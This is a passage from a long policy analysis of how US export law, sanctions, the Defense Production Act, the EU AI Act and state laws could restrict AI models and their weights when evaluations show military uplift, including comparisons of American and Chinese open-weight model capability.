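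The bill would not restrict any model until BIS imposed a license requirement through a list entry, an end-use control or a letter. The Secretary would have to tell two congressional committees about planned regulations, the risk behind them and their economic effects, but the committees could not block the regulations. This duty covers regulations, so a private letter like the one to Anthropic might not trigger it.

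Rozenshtein treats the House vote as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. The sponsor, Representative Lawler, said much the same in the debate, but another supporter, Representative Amo, said only that the law did not cover it "explicitly". The views of House members in 2026 are also weak evidence of what Congress meant when it passed ECRA in 2018. BIS's own support for the bill is more telling, and WilmerHale infers from it that BIS thought it needed a change in the statute.

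### Licenses for chips that foreign companies rent

BIS issued a rule without waiting for the Senate. Since November 19, 2026, section 744.24 of the EAR has required suppliers of advanced chips to get a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to give more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

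A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The limit therefore equals about 760 H100s. BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centers, so a company can't avoid the limit by renting 400 H100s at each of two connected sites.

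The rule ties the license requirement to the movement or use of chips already subject to the EAR, and does not declare remote access to be an export. If a data center in Norway imported its chips for local customers and later starts renting them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a 90-day deadline, under which data centers that were already serving such companies above the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The only general exclusion is for systems that only recommend products or content, and according to National Law Review (2026), even these require a filing with BIS.

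| Situation | License required under section 744.24? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Norway | Yes, at about 15.8 million TPP |
| A Chinese company rents 700 H100s in Norway | No, at about 11.1 million TPP |
| A Norwegian company uses 1,000 H100s there to run a model solely for a Chinese company | Probably, because the computing power is for the Chinese company |
| The missile laboratory queries a model hosted on a few servers in Norway | No, because it uses too little computing power |
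| The missile laboratory queries a model hosted in California | No, because nobody exports the chips |

The Norwegian company's case shows that the rule can restrict access to models when a foreign company uses them at very large scale. WilmerHale warns suppliers that the rule can apply when a data center's permitted customer provides AI models to someone in a restricted country. But the license requirement depends on how much computing power the Chinese company gets, so it would be the same for a model that designs missile seekers and one that only translates text.

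The missile laboratory would rarely reach the limit. Suppose 50 engineers each ask 200 questions a day and get 2,000 tokens per answer. That averages about 230 tokens per second, which a few servers could probably handle. Even ten servers with eight H100s each would be only about a tenth of the limit. The rule could stop a Chinese company from training a large model on rented chips, but it would do little to limit the help a weapons team could get from an existing model.

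BIS could try the same approach with weights. If a developer stored its weights in Singapore, BIS might say that letting a Chinese laboratory query them changed their end user and was therefore an in-country transfer. This argument would not work for weights stored in California, because an in-country transfer has to take place in a foreign country. A developer could avoid such a rule by serving its Chinese customers from American servers.

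Whether BIS had the authority to issue section 744.24 is also uncertain. WilmerHale calls the rule a significant exception to the 2009 opinion, and finds it notable that BIS acted without the legal change it had requested. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about earlier data center deals "contestable". If BIS's authority over rented chips is open to question, its authority over answers from a model that never left the country is even weaker.

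### Checking who the users are

A developer that has to restrict access also needs to know who its users are. The June letter did not apply to permanent residents of the United States, so knowing each user's nationality would not have been enough. An internet address gives only a rough location, and a Canadian passport doesn't show whether its holder is a permanent resident. To tell which users the letter covered, Anthropic would have needed identity documents from everyone and immigration papers from many of them.

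Business customers are harder to check. One company account may serve hundreds of employees of different nationalities, like the Canadian programmers at Legion LegalTech. If the company builds the model into an app, the answers may go to the app's own customers. The model's developer never deals with these customers, so it would have to rely on the company to check them.

The EAR do not always require that much certainty. For downloads of certain encryption products, BIS accepts an automatic check that the downloading computer's address does not belong to a foreign government, provided the downloader also sees a notice about export controls and confirms that the software is not for government use. A developer could add similar checks cheaply, but a missile laboratory would get past them by connecting from a non-government address and lying about the intended use.

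Section 744.24 requires more, because a chip supplier is expected to obtain records showing whether a data center's customers belong to companies from restricted countries. This is practical when a data center has only a few customers renting hundreds of chips. A developer could investigate its largest API customers in the same way, which would also make distillation harder. It could not do this for millions of small accounts, and the missile laboratory could easily be using one of them.

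If a model is dangerous in the wrong hands, the developer would do better to approve its users in advance, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The government could then review a list of organizations, and the developer would not have to guess users' nationalities. Most Americans and most people abroad would lose access to the model.

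## Published weights, foreign models and stolen copies

A developer can check its users and apply for licenses only while it controls every copy of its model. The missile laboratory in the seeker example would not need the developer's permission if the developer published the weights, if someone stole them, or if a Chinese company released a model that was nearly as good.

### What counts as published

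The exclusion for published material, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, depends on release to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". An author can also send an unpublished dataset or algorithm to a journal's foreign reviewers, provided the author intends to make it public on acceptance.

The terms of release therefore affect whether weights count as published. GLM-5.2's license lets anyone pass copies on, and an American model released on the same terms would clearly qualify. A developer that gives its weights only to approved researchers and forbids them to share the file has probably not published the weights. WilmerHale made a similar point about the 2025 control, which exempted open-weight models "depending on the terms of their license".

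### Whether BIS could narrow the exclusion

BIS could amend the exclusion because it is in BIS's own regulations. The exclusion already has two exceptions. One is for encryption, where BIS has kept a 1990s provision under which posting source code online can count as an export.

BIS has since given up most of its control over published encryption. *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) removed many published object-code programs from BIS's jurisdiction. BIS reasoned that anyone could already download them, so keeping jurisdiction would have no effect on export policy. For published source code, *§ 742.15 Encryption items* now requires only that the publisher email BIS a copy or a web address, and only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography".

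The other exception covers computer files for making guns. A file posted online remains subject to the EAR if it is ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to make a firearm, or its frame or receiver. This is a better precedent for weights because it covers files that a machine can use directly, but not books about gunsmithing. But a gun file is used to make one controlled product, whereas a general-purpose model can write almost anything. BIS would still need wording that picks out the dangerous models, which was also the difficulty with the drone results.

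Narrowing the exclusion would only bring the weights back within BIS's jurisdiction. BIS would also have to create a license requirement for them, since ECCN 4E091 is gone, and make clear that posting the file counts as an export. In 2011 BIS said that a company did not violate the EAR by posting mass-market encryption software for anonymous download, even if people all over the world downloaded it.

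All of this would have to happen before the developer uploaded the file. Officials who learned of a planned release at the last minute could send an "is informed" letter, because unpublished weights are still subject to the EAR. However, the exclusion doesn't expressly require publication to be authorized. A developer could argue that the weights left BIS's jurisdiction the moment it posted them, and the government would have no obvious precedent for disputing this.

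Even a well-drafted change would currently affect few of the best open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the United States has no open-weight model that competes with Chinese ones on price and performance.

### Free speech and weights

A developer told not to publish its weights would probably sue under the First Amendment. *Junger*, the surviving appellate ruling from the encryption cases, protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Scholars disagree about whether that reasoning extends to weights.

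In a 2024 Lawfare essay, Rozenshtein argued that the First Amendment gives no general right to distribute model weights. People read source code to see how a program works, but nobody can learn much by reading the billions of numbers in a weights file. On this view, the file is closer to a machine part than to a document. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Peter Salib goes further and argues that the Constitution doesn't protect even a model's answers, because they are not what any person is trying to say.

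Other scholars favor broader protection. In *Is Data Speech?* (2014), Jane Bambauer argued that the First Amendment should cover data because people use it to learn about the world. A weights file is data, and some researchers study weights to learn how models work. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that much of what models produce is protected, partly because users have a right to receive information and to use models in creating their own speech. If they are right, a ban on publishing weights could burden the speech of everyone who would have used the model, even if the weights express nothing.

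Rozenshtein seems right about the file itself, but the argument about users is harder to dismiss when the government wants to ban a whole class of general-purpose models. A court could also assume, without deciding, that weights are speech and still uphold the ban. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

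The nearest precedent for a case about military uplift is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge accepted that the article could help another country build one sooner. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. The judge also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapon design even if a private citizen worked it out. Congress has passed no comparable law for AI models.

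Under these precedents, BIS would have a reasonable chance of defending a ban on publishing one named model if it had a result like CAISI's seeker test and no comparable model was already online. A ban on every model above a computing threshold would be harder to defend, since many of those models might be harmless. A ban on papers about training methods would probably fail because people read them for the ideas.

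BIS would also need better procedures. One objection in the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion was the lack of court review. ECRA excludes most ordinary court review of BIS's decisions, so Congress might have to restore some of it before a licensing system for publication could survive a First Amendment challenge.

### US policy on open weights since 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, advised President Biden on whether to restrict open-weight models. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew, possibly by restricting access to some weights.

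The January 2025 control on closed weights exempted published weights, consistent with this advice. Policy then moved toward encouraging publication. President Trump revoked the order that had led to NTIA's report, and his July 2025 AI Action Plan supported open-weight models as a way to spread American technology. The first group of recommendations in the House committee's November 2026 report is headed "Build the American Alternative".

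CAISI now does some of the monitoring that NTIA recommended by testing leading open-weight models. But if BIS narrowed the published exclusion in response to a test result, it would go against the administration's stated preference for more American open-weight models.

### How far behind Chinese models are

US export law gives the government little control over weights that a Chinese company trains in China and publishes. These weights are not of US origin. The foreign direct product rule for weights never covered published ones, and BIS has now repealed it. The effect that a control on American weights can have therefore depends on how much worse the Chinese ones are.

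In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and combined the results with a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

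probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI chose the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then converted abilities to a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so if it solves a task half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should solve it about 7 percent of the time. CAISI calculated the lag in months by comparing the dates on which American and Chinese models reached the same ability.

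DeepSeek's own figures made V4 look much closer, about level with American models released two months before it. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and some of them were private, so developers could not easily have trained for them. On GPQA Diamond, a public science exam, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, they scored about 32 and 71 percent. The hacking gap probably matters more to a military user, who needs the model to carry out tasks. DeepSeek seems to have been more modest in its technical paper. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes its estimate that V4 trails the frontier by three to six months.

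UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, used a simpler method. The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, then looked for an earlier closed model that did about as well as the open one. They measured the lag as the number of months between the two releases. They did the same for simulated attacks on whole networks. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 that month for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

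| Open-weight model | Tester | What it tested | Comparable closed model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five domains combined | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
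| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before its developer was due to publish the weights. UK AISI / CAISI reported that K3 completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps in AISI's April test, so K3 was roughly five months behind on this simulation. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

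Another part of the joint test shows that a lag of months can hide a large gap in a specific ability. The testers asked K3 to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. An army that wanted this ability would have gained very little from K3, however few months it was behind the leading models.

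Most of the detailed evidence behind these estimates is about hacking, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. Nobody has published an estimate of the lag for designing missile seekers. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The Chinese military may have access to models that Chinese companies have not released, in which case its lag would be shorter than that of the publicly released models.

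The gap also keeps changing. Kimi K3 ranked third on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the gap might grow to nine months, because Chinese developers were losing access to rented chips and American companies were making distillation harder. If that is right, chip controls also keep any control on weights useful for longer.

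### A year-long rule and a lag of months

Suppose an American developer releases a closed model and CAISI finds that it can design seekers. A control on the weights hinders the missile laboratory only until a comparable open-weight model appears. The table shows how much of that time is left when each kind of control takes effect, assuming officials start when the model is released and a temporary 0Y521 entry takes two months.

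| Control | Takes effect after release | Time left if the lag is 4 months | Time left if the lag is 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | A few days | About 4 months | About 8 months |
| 0Y521 entry | 2 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| New control-list entry | 12 months | None; 8 months late | None; 4 months late |
| General rule already in force | Immediately | 4 months | 8 months |

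A year is not a pessimistic assumption, since BIS took eighteen months just to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule after announcing that it would. According to National Law Review, Commerce's regulatory plan had committed BIS to repealing the rule by the end of September 2026, but BIS missed that date.

A control written for one model will therefore usually come too late unless it is a letter or a temporary entry. A general rule for models above some capability level would work better, because officials would write it once and it would apply to each new model on the day of its release. But they would have to keep raising the level as open-weight models improved. Otherwise the rule would restrict American products that had good foreign substitutes, as the limits on encryption keys did. Officials would also need test results before each release, and the voluntary preview of up to 30 days in the June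 2026 order would give them some of the time needed to get them.

Officials also need to know quickly when a foreign model makes a control pointless. A report from the think tank CNAS proposes that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese model release, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Three days is very short for testing military uplift, but it might be enough to identify which controls BIS should review.

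### What a delay is worth

Even a few months' delay may be worth having. If the missile laboratory needs 36 months to finish its seeker unaided, and a good model would cut the remaining work by a third, it would finish in 24 months with the American weights. If it had to wait six months for a comparable Chinese model, it would have 30 months of work left, which the model would cut to 20. It would then finish after 26 months, two months later than with the American weights.

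A two-month delay probably doesn't matter much to a missile program in peacetime, but during a war it could mean the missile arrives after the fighting it was meant for. A force that wanted the model for immediate use, such as writing flight code for drones it already had, would lose the whole six months.

The case for delay is stronger in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the time. UK AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare before others get the same capabilities without safeguards. If a company fixes a flaw in those months, the flaw is permanently removed for customers who install the update. This works only if defenders have the model, which is why the security specialists objected to the June 2026 order. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that they also pointed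 out that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

Another argument is that a lead gives the United States room to be careful. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that democracies need as large a lead as possible so that they can slow down when necessary. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. A control on weights raises the same question. Six months is useful if officials can say what they or the defenders will do with it, and BIS has not yet had to explain this for any of its controls.

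### Stolen copies

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer that in a little over 13 minutes. An employee could also carry it out of the building on a pocket-sized drive.

Export law does very little to prevent the theft of model weights, because a license requirement constrains companies that want to comply, and an intelligence service would not rely on those. A thief who sends the weights abroad without a license breaks the law, but someone willing to steal them for a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to be deterred by one more offense. The developer may not have broken any export rule, since it did not choose to send the weights anywhere.

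In 2024, prosecutors used trade-secret law to charge the Google engineer Linwei Ding with taking confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. Prosecution can punish a thief, but it can't recover a file that has already reached a foreign laboratory.

Leaks can also turn a restricted release into a public one. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put them online for anyone to download. The published exclusion does not say who has to make the material public, so a later user could claim that leaked weights count as published. BIS would surely object, but the legal answer would make little difference once a foreign army had a copy.

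Distillation also bypasses the security protecting model weights, because it does not require a copy of them. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency said that Chinese developers had used distillation to extract capabilities from leading American models, according to The Korea Times.

### Security as a condition of a license

BIS can make better use of licensing by attaching security requirements to its permission, as License Exception AIA did with its limit on how fast data could leave. At a limit of one megabit per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days, giving the operator a good chance of noticing.

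The RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, offers a way to decide how strict such conditions should be. It describes 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building, and defines five levels of security. The lowest stops amateurs, the third stops criminal gangs and many insiders, and the fifth is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND judged that developers could not reach the fifth level soon without help from national security agencies.

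Stopping a foreign military intelligence service that badly wanted an American model would require the fourth or fifth security level. Companies have aimed lower. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it added limits on outgoing data but did not claim it could stop a state that targeted it specifically. A license condition that required only normal commercial security would therefore not protect against the attackers that matter most here.

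A larger problem is that a developer needs no export license to keep weights in the United States, where the most valuable copies usually are. If BIS set strict conditions only for foreign data centers, a thief could steal the weights from one in California instead. BIS could partly fix this through deemed exports. If it put the weights back on the control list and removed the exemption for regular employees, a developer would need a license before many of its foreign engineers could study them, and BIS could require the company to secure its American sites as a condition of that license.

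This would give a developer with many foreign staff a strong reason to improve its security. But the condition would not apply to a developer with no foreign staff, even though its weights would be just as worth stealing. Export controls are also a very indirect way to secure weights held in the United States.

### Controls in other countries

If an ally with no export control on model weights received an American model's weights, the United States would have to rely on its own reexport rules to stop the weights from reaching other countries. The European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan all extended their export controls in 2024 or 2025, mainly to quantum computers and equipment or technology for making chips, but none of those revisions added AI model weights.

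Other countries' general export rules could still apply to model weights in some cases. The EU and the UK, for example, can require a license for an unlisted item intended for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. But the Wassenaar lists, on which their controls are largely based, also exempt software and technology in the public domain. A British or French developer could therefore publish a dangerous model as easily as an American developer could.

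China restricts some exports of AI technology too. In August 2020 it added several AI technologies, including speech synthesis and personalized content recommendation, to its catalogue of technologies that need government permission for export. Many observers connected the change with American pressure on the owner of TikTok to sell its US business. Parts of the catalogue might cover a modern language model, but China has let its companies publish the weights of their leading models. The House Homeland Security Committee describes this as a strategy to make other countries depend on Chinese technology.

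China could stop publishing model weights, especially if its companies want to charge for their best models. Armed forces in Russia or Iran might then lose their easiest source of near-frontier models. That would make a control on American weights more useful against them, though no more useful against China's own military.

### How allies reacted to the June 2026 order

US allies as well as adversaries lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026, which angered some allied politicians. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a country that relies on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". According to the National Law Review, President Macron warned at the G7 summit that the ability to "turn off the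 switch" from one day to the next would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies building on their models. He was speaking at a lunch that President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also attended.

The order's effect on policy is harder to judge. The European Commission had proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package, meant to strengthen European chips, AI and cloud services, earlier that month. Canada's new AI strategy, which promised more choice of AI tools, came out the week before the summit. Both governments already wanted to depend less on the United States, and the order gave them a strong example of why.

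But they have few alternatives. The National Law Review reports that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, and that many "sovereign" models are adaptations of American or Chinese ones. Singapore's main national model, SEA-LION, is now built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as is K2 Think from the United Arab Emirates. A government worried about losing an American model overnight can download a Chinese one and keep it. The United States would need allied governments to adopt matching controls on weights, which is harder to ask for after an order that cut off their hospitals and researchers.

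## Other institutions that could bind a developer

Export law is one of several ways to restrict a developer whose model gives a foreign military an advantage. The others differ mainly in what triggers them and whether they apply to Americans inside the United States. Congress passed the older ones long before language models existed, and the newer ones mostly address dangers to the public rather than advantages to foreign militaries.

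### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President direct private companies to meet national defense needs. According to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), the government can offer loans to increase production, set up voluntary agreements with industry, and require companies to put its orders first.

The Defense Production Act mostly gives the government ways to get more of something. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports, for instance, that President Trump invoked the Act in June 2026 to deal with bottlenecks in munitions production. If CAISI found that a model could design missile seekers, the Pentagon might use the Act to obtain the model for itself. Officials threatened something similar in February 2026, when Anthropic would not open its models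 to unrestricted military use. Joel Dodge, an attorney at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe.

The Act also lets the President allocate materials and services for national defense. A government lawyer could argue that this power includes keeping a model from certain customers, but that reading would be unusual, and a developer would contest it.

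The Act has been more useful for collecting information. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used it to make developers report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to describe their training plans, who held the weights, how they protected those weights, and their safety test results. Companies were to start reporting in January 2024 (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). BIS later proposed a rule to collect the reports every quarter but never finalized it, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

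For about a year, developers had to send certain test results to the department that writes the export controls, so the first step from a finding to a restriction didn't depend entirely on their goodwill. The order mainly covered biological weapons, software exploits and models that copy themselves, so a developer could have met its duty without ever testing whether its model could help with a missile. Reporting a result also doesn't restrict anything by itself. A President could restore the duty with a new order and add conventional weapons to it, which would probably be the easiest improvement to the present system.

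### Sanctions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most of the resulting sanctions. If OFAC blocked the missile laboratory, American companies could not supply it with goods or services, including answers from a model in California. This ban would apply whether or not using a model counts as an export. OFAC can also impose civil penalties on a company that didn't know whom it was serving, while most end-use controls depend on what the company knew.

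Sanctions therefore work rather well against a named adversary, although it can evade them by opening an account through a front company. They are much less suited to acting on a finding about a model. OFAC could block the laboratory whether or not any model could design a seeker, and the model's abilities would be a poor reason to sanction a programmer in Toronto. According to the Harvard Law Review, OFAC has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, and an existing emergency order on foreign threats to American information technology is a poor fit because it deals with imports and calls for officials to identify particular adversaries.

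The main legal obstacle is the exemption for informational materials, which also limits section 4817. The exemption bars the government from regulating the export of such materials, even indirectly. In 2020 two federal courts blocked parts of President Trump's ban on the video app TikTok, largely because its users exchanged informational materials. An AI developer would rely heavily on those rulings.

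OFAC interprets the exemption for informational materials as protecting only materials that already exist at the time of the transaction. A model generates each answer on request, so its answers would get little protection under this interpretation. The weights do exist beforehand, but people don't read them. The government could therefore argue that neither the answers nor the weights are exempt. A court might hesitate to accept that a service whose main product is text involves no informational materials.

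### Secrecy orders and Restricted Data

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can bar an American from disclosing an invention even to another American, whereas export law and sanctions apply only when a transaction involves a foreigner or a foreign destination. The patent office shows sensitive applications to the defense agencies, and if the head of an agency thinks that disclosure would harm national security, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. An inventor who violates it can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can appeal the order to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation.

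An official opinion that disclosure would be harmful is fairly close to a finding of uplift. In 1978 the patent office, at the NSA's request, put a secrecy order on a cipher device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. The government dropped the order within months, after protests.

A patent secrecy order can be imposed only after somebody applies for a patent. Developers keep their weights as trade secrets, and applying for a patent would defeat the purpose of keeping them secret. An order might cover a new training method that a company tried to patent, but it would not stop the company from selling access to a model.

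Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is Restricted Data from the moment someone works it out, without an application or a prior decision by an official. It stays restricted until the government declassifies it. Anyone who passes it on with reason to believe it will help a foreign nation can be imprisoned. The government can also ask a court to stop publication, as it did in the *Progressive* case.

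If a model gave someone in Ohio a working design for a nuclear weapon, the answer would probably be Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. It is unsettled whether a weights file that could produce that answer is also Restricted Data. The Act does not cover the design of a seeker for a conventional missile, because that is not nuclear weapon design. Congress could create a similar category for other weapons, but it would be hard to separate missile guidance from ordinary engineering. Nuclear weapon design is a much narrower subject, and the government had most of the experts when Congress created Restricted Data.

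### European and state law

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has capabilities that could create "systemic risk", meaning harm, for example to public health or security, that has a large effect on the EU market. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can also examine the model. If it has serious and substantiated concerns, it can tell the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market, or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

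The EU AI Act's power to take a model off the market because of what it can do applies to American developers who sell in Europe. But it protects Europe, so withdrawing a model there would cut off hospitals in Lyon without affecting the missile laboratory's account in China. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. This would exempt a model built only for an army's engineers, but not a general-purpose model that an army also uses. The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but not conventional arms.

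American states have been more cautious. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that resemble existing industry practice became law. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Under SB 53 the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation but cannot block a model. Anthropic supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

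Unlike the export rules, SB 53 sets a rough baseline by disregarding dangers from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, including by the US military.

State laws may not last. In a December 2025 order, the president sought to discourage state rules and called for federal legislation to override them (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

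### Voluntary commitments and release decisions

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (Forbes, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. If an auditor told the board that a model could design seekers, the accord would not legally oblige the board to act.

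The government's testing framework is harder to classify because nobody outside the process can check what it requires. The June 2 executive order called for it, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finished it in early August but did not publish it. The think tank argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, which is plausible after the June letters. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

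Developers can also hold back a model voluntarily. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, and HSF Kramer reports that only the US government and a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and technology companies could test it. OpenAI planned a similar limit on GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions. These decisions took effect faster than any rule could, and they applied to Americans and foreigners alike.

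They also depend on which risks the developer chose to address. OpenAI's framework has gaps on conventional weapons, so a seeker result might never arise there, or might arise without triggering any action. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners in June is a weaker example of a developer's own decision, because the company acted at the government's request.

### The alternatives compared

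| Institution | What triggers action | Who decides | Who is bound | Covers use at home? | Speed | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export law, by letter | An unacceptable risk in BIS's view | BIS | The company that gets the letter | Only by foreign persons | Days | Courts, on constitutional or statutory limits |
| Defense Production Act | A national defense need | The President or a department acting for him | Companies under an order | Yes, but mainly to obtain supply or information | Days to months | Courts |
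| IEEPA sanctions | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | The President and the Treasury | Anyone under US jurisdiction | Only if there is a foreign interest | Days, once an emergency exists | Courts, usually with deference |
| Secrecy order | A patent application that an agency considers harmful | The agency and the patent office | The inventor and others with notice of the order | Yes | Months | The Secretary of Commerce; courts on compensation |
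| Restricted Data | Information about nuclear weapons | Congress, in the statute | Everyone | Yes | Immediate | Courts |
| EU AI Act | A breach of duties, or serious concern about systemic risk | The European Commission | Developers that sell in the EU | Yes, within the EU | Probably months | EU courts |
| California's SB 53 | A missing report or false statement | The state attorney general | Large developers | Yes, but cannot block a model | Months or longer | State courts |
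| White House accord | An internal or outside audit | The company | The six signatories | If the company chooses | The company's choice | No court |
| Release decision | The developer's own policy | The developer | The developer and its users | Yes | Hours or days | Nobody outside, unless the developer agrees |

None of the rows lists military uplift as the trigger, though a finding of uplift could be evidence in several. The laws that bind Americans at home either cover a narrow subject, such as nuclear weapons, or do not let officials block a model. US law currently has no equivalent to the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

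Institutions that can act quickly tend to face less review. BIS can act in days partly because it doesn't have to persuade a judge that its evidence is good. Restricted Data avoids this problem because Congress defined the category in advance. Congress could do that for one type of weapon, but defining a category for everything a language model might help with would be much harder.

### Foreign gains and dangers from any user

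Export law is commonly thought to restrict foreigners while leaving domestic users and the US military free. If so, it should be a suitable response to a finding that a model would help a foreign adversary, but not to a finding that the model is dangerous in anyone's hands.

This is mostly right for weights. The missile laboratory could use a seeker design, but an ordinary American who downloaded it would have no munition to put it in. Requiring a license to send the weights abroad would keep them from the laboratory while letting American defense contractors keep using them. Withdrawing the model altogether would also prevent the Chinese gain, but American contractors would lose the model too.

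The view is only half right for access to a hosted model, because an American user could pass answers on to the laboratory. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that nothing in the June order prevented this. The American might need a license to forward an answer containing controlled technology, but not to forward general engineering help. A state laboratory may need only one such helper, so leaving domestic users unrestricted is a serious weakness even when the finding is about a foreign adversary.

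The June shutdown also cut off domestic users. The letter applied to "any destination worldwide", so read literally it covered an American soldier using the model at a base in Germany. Allied forces had the same status as other foreign persons.

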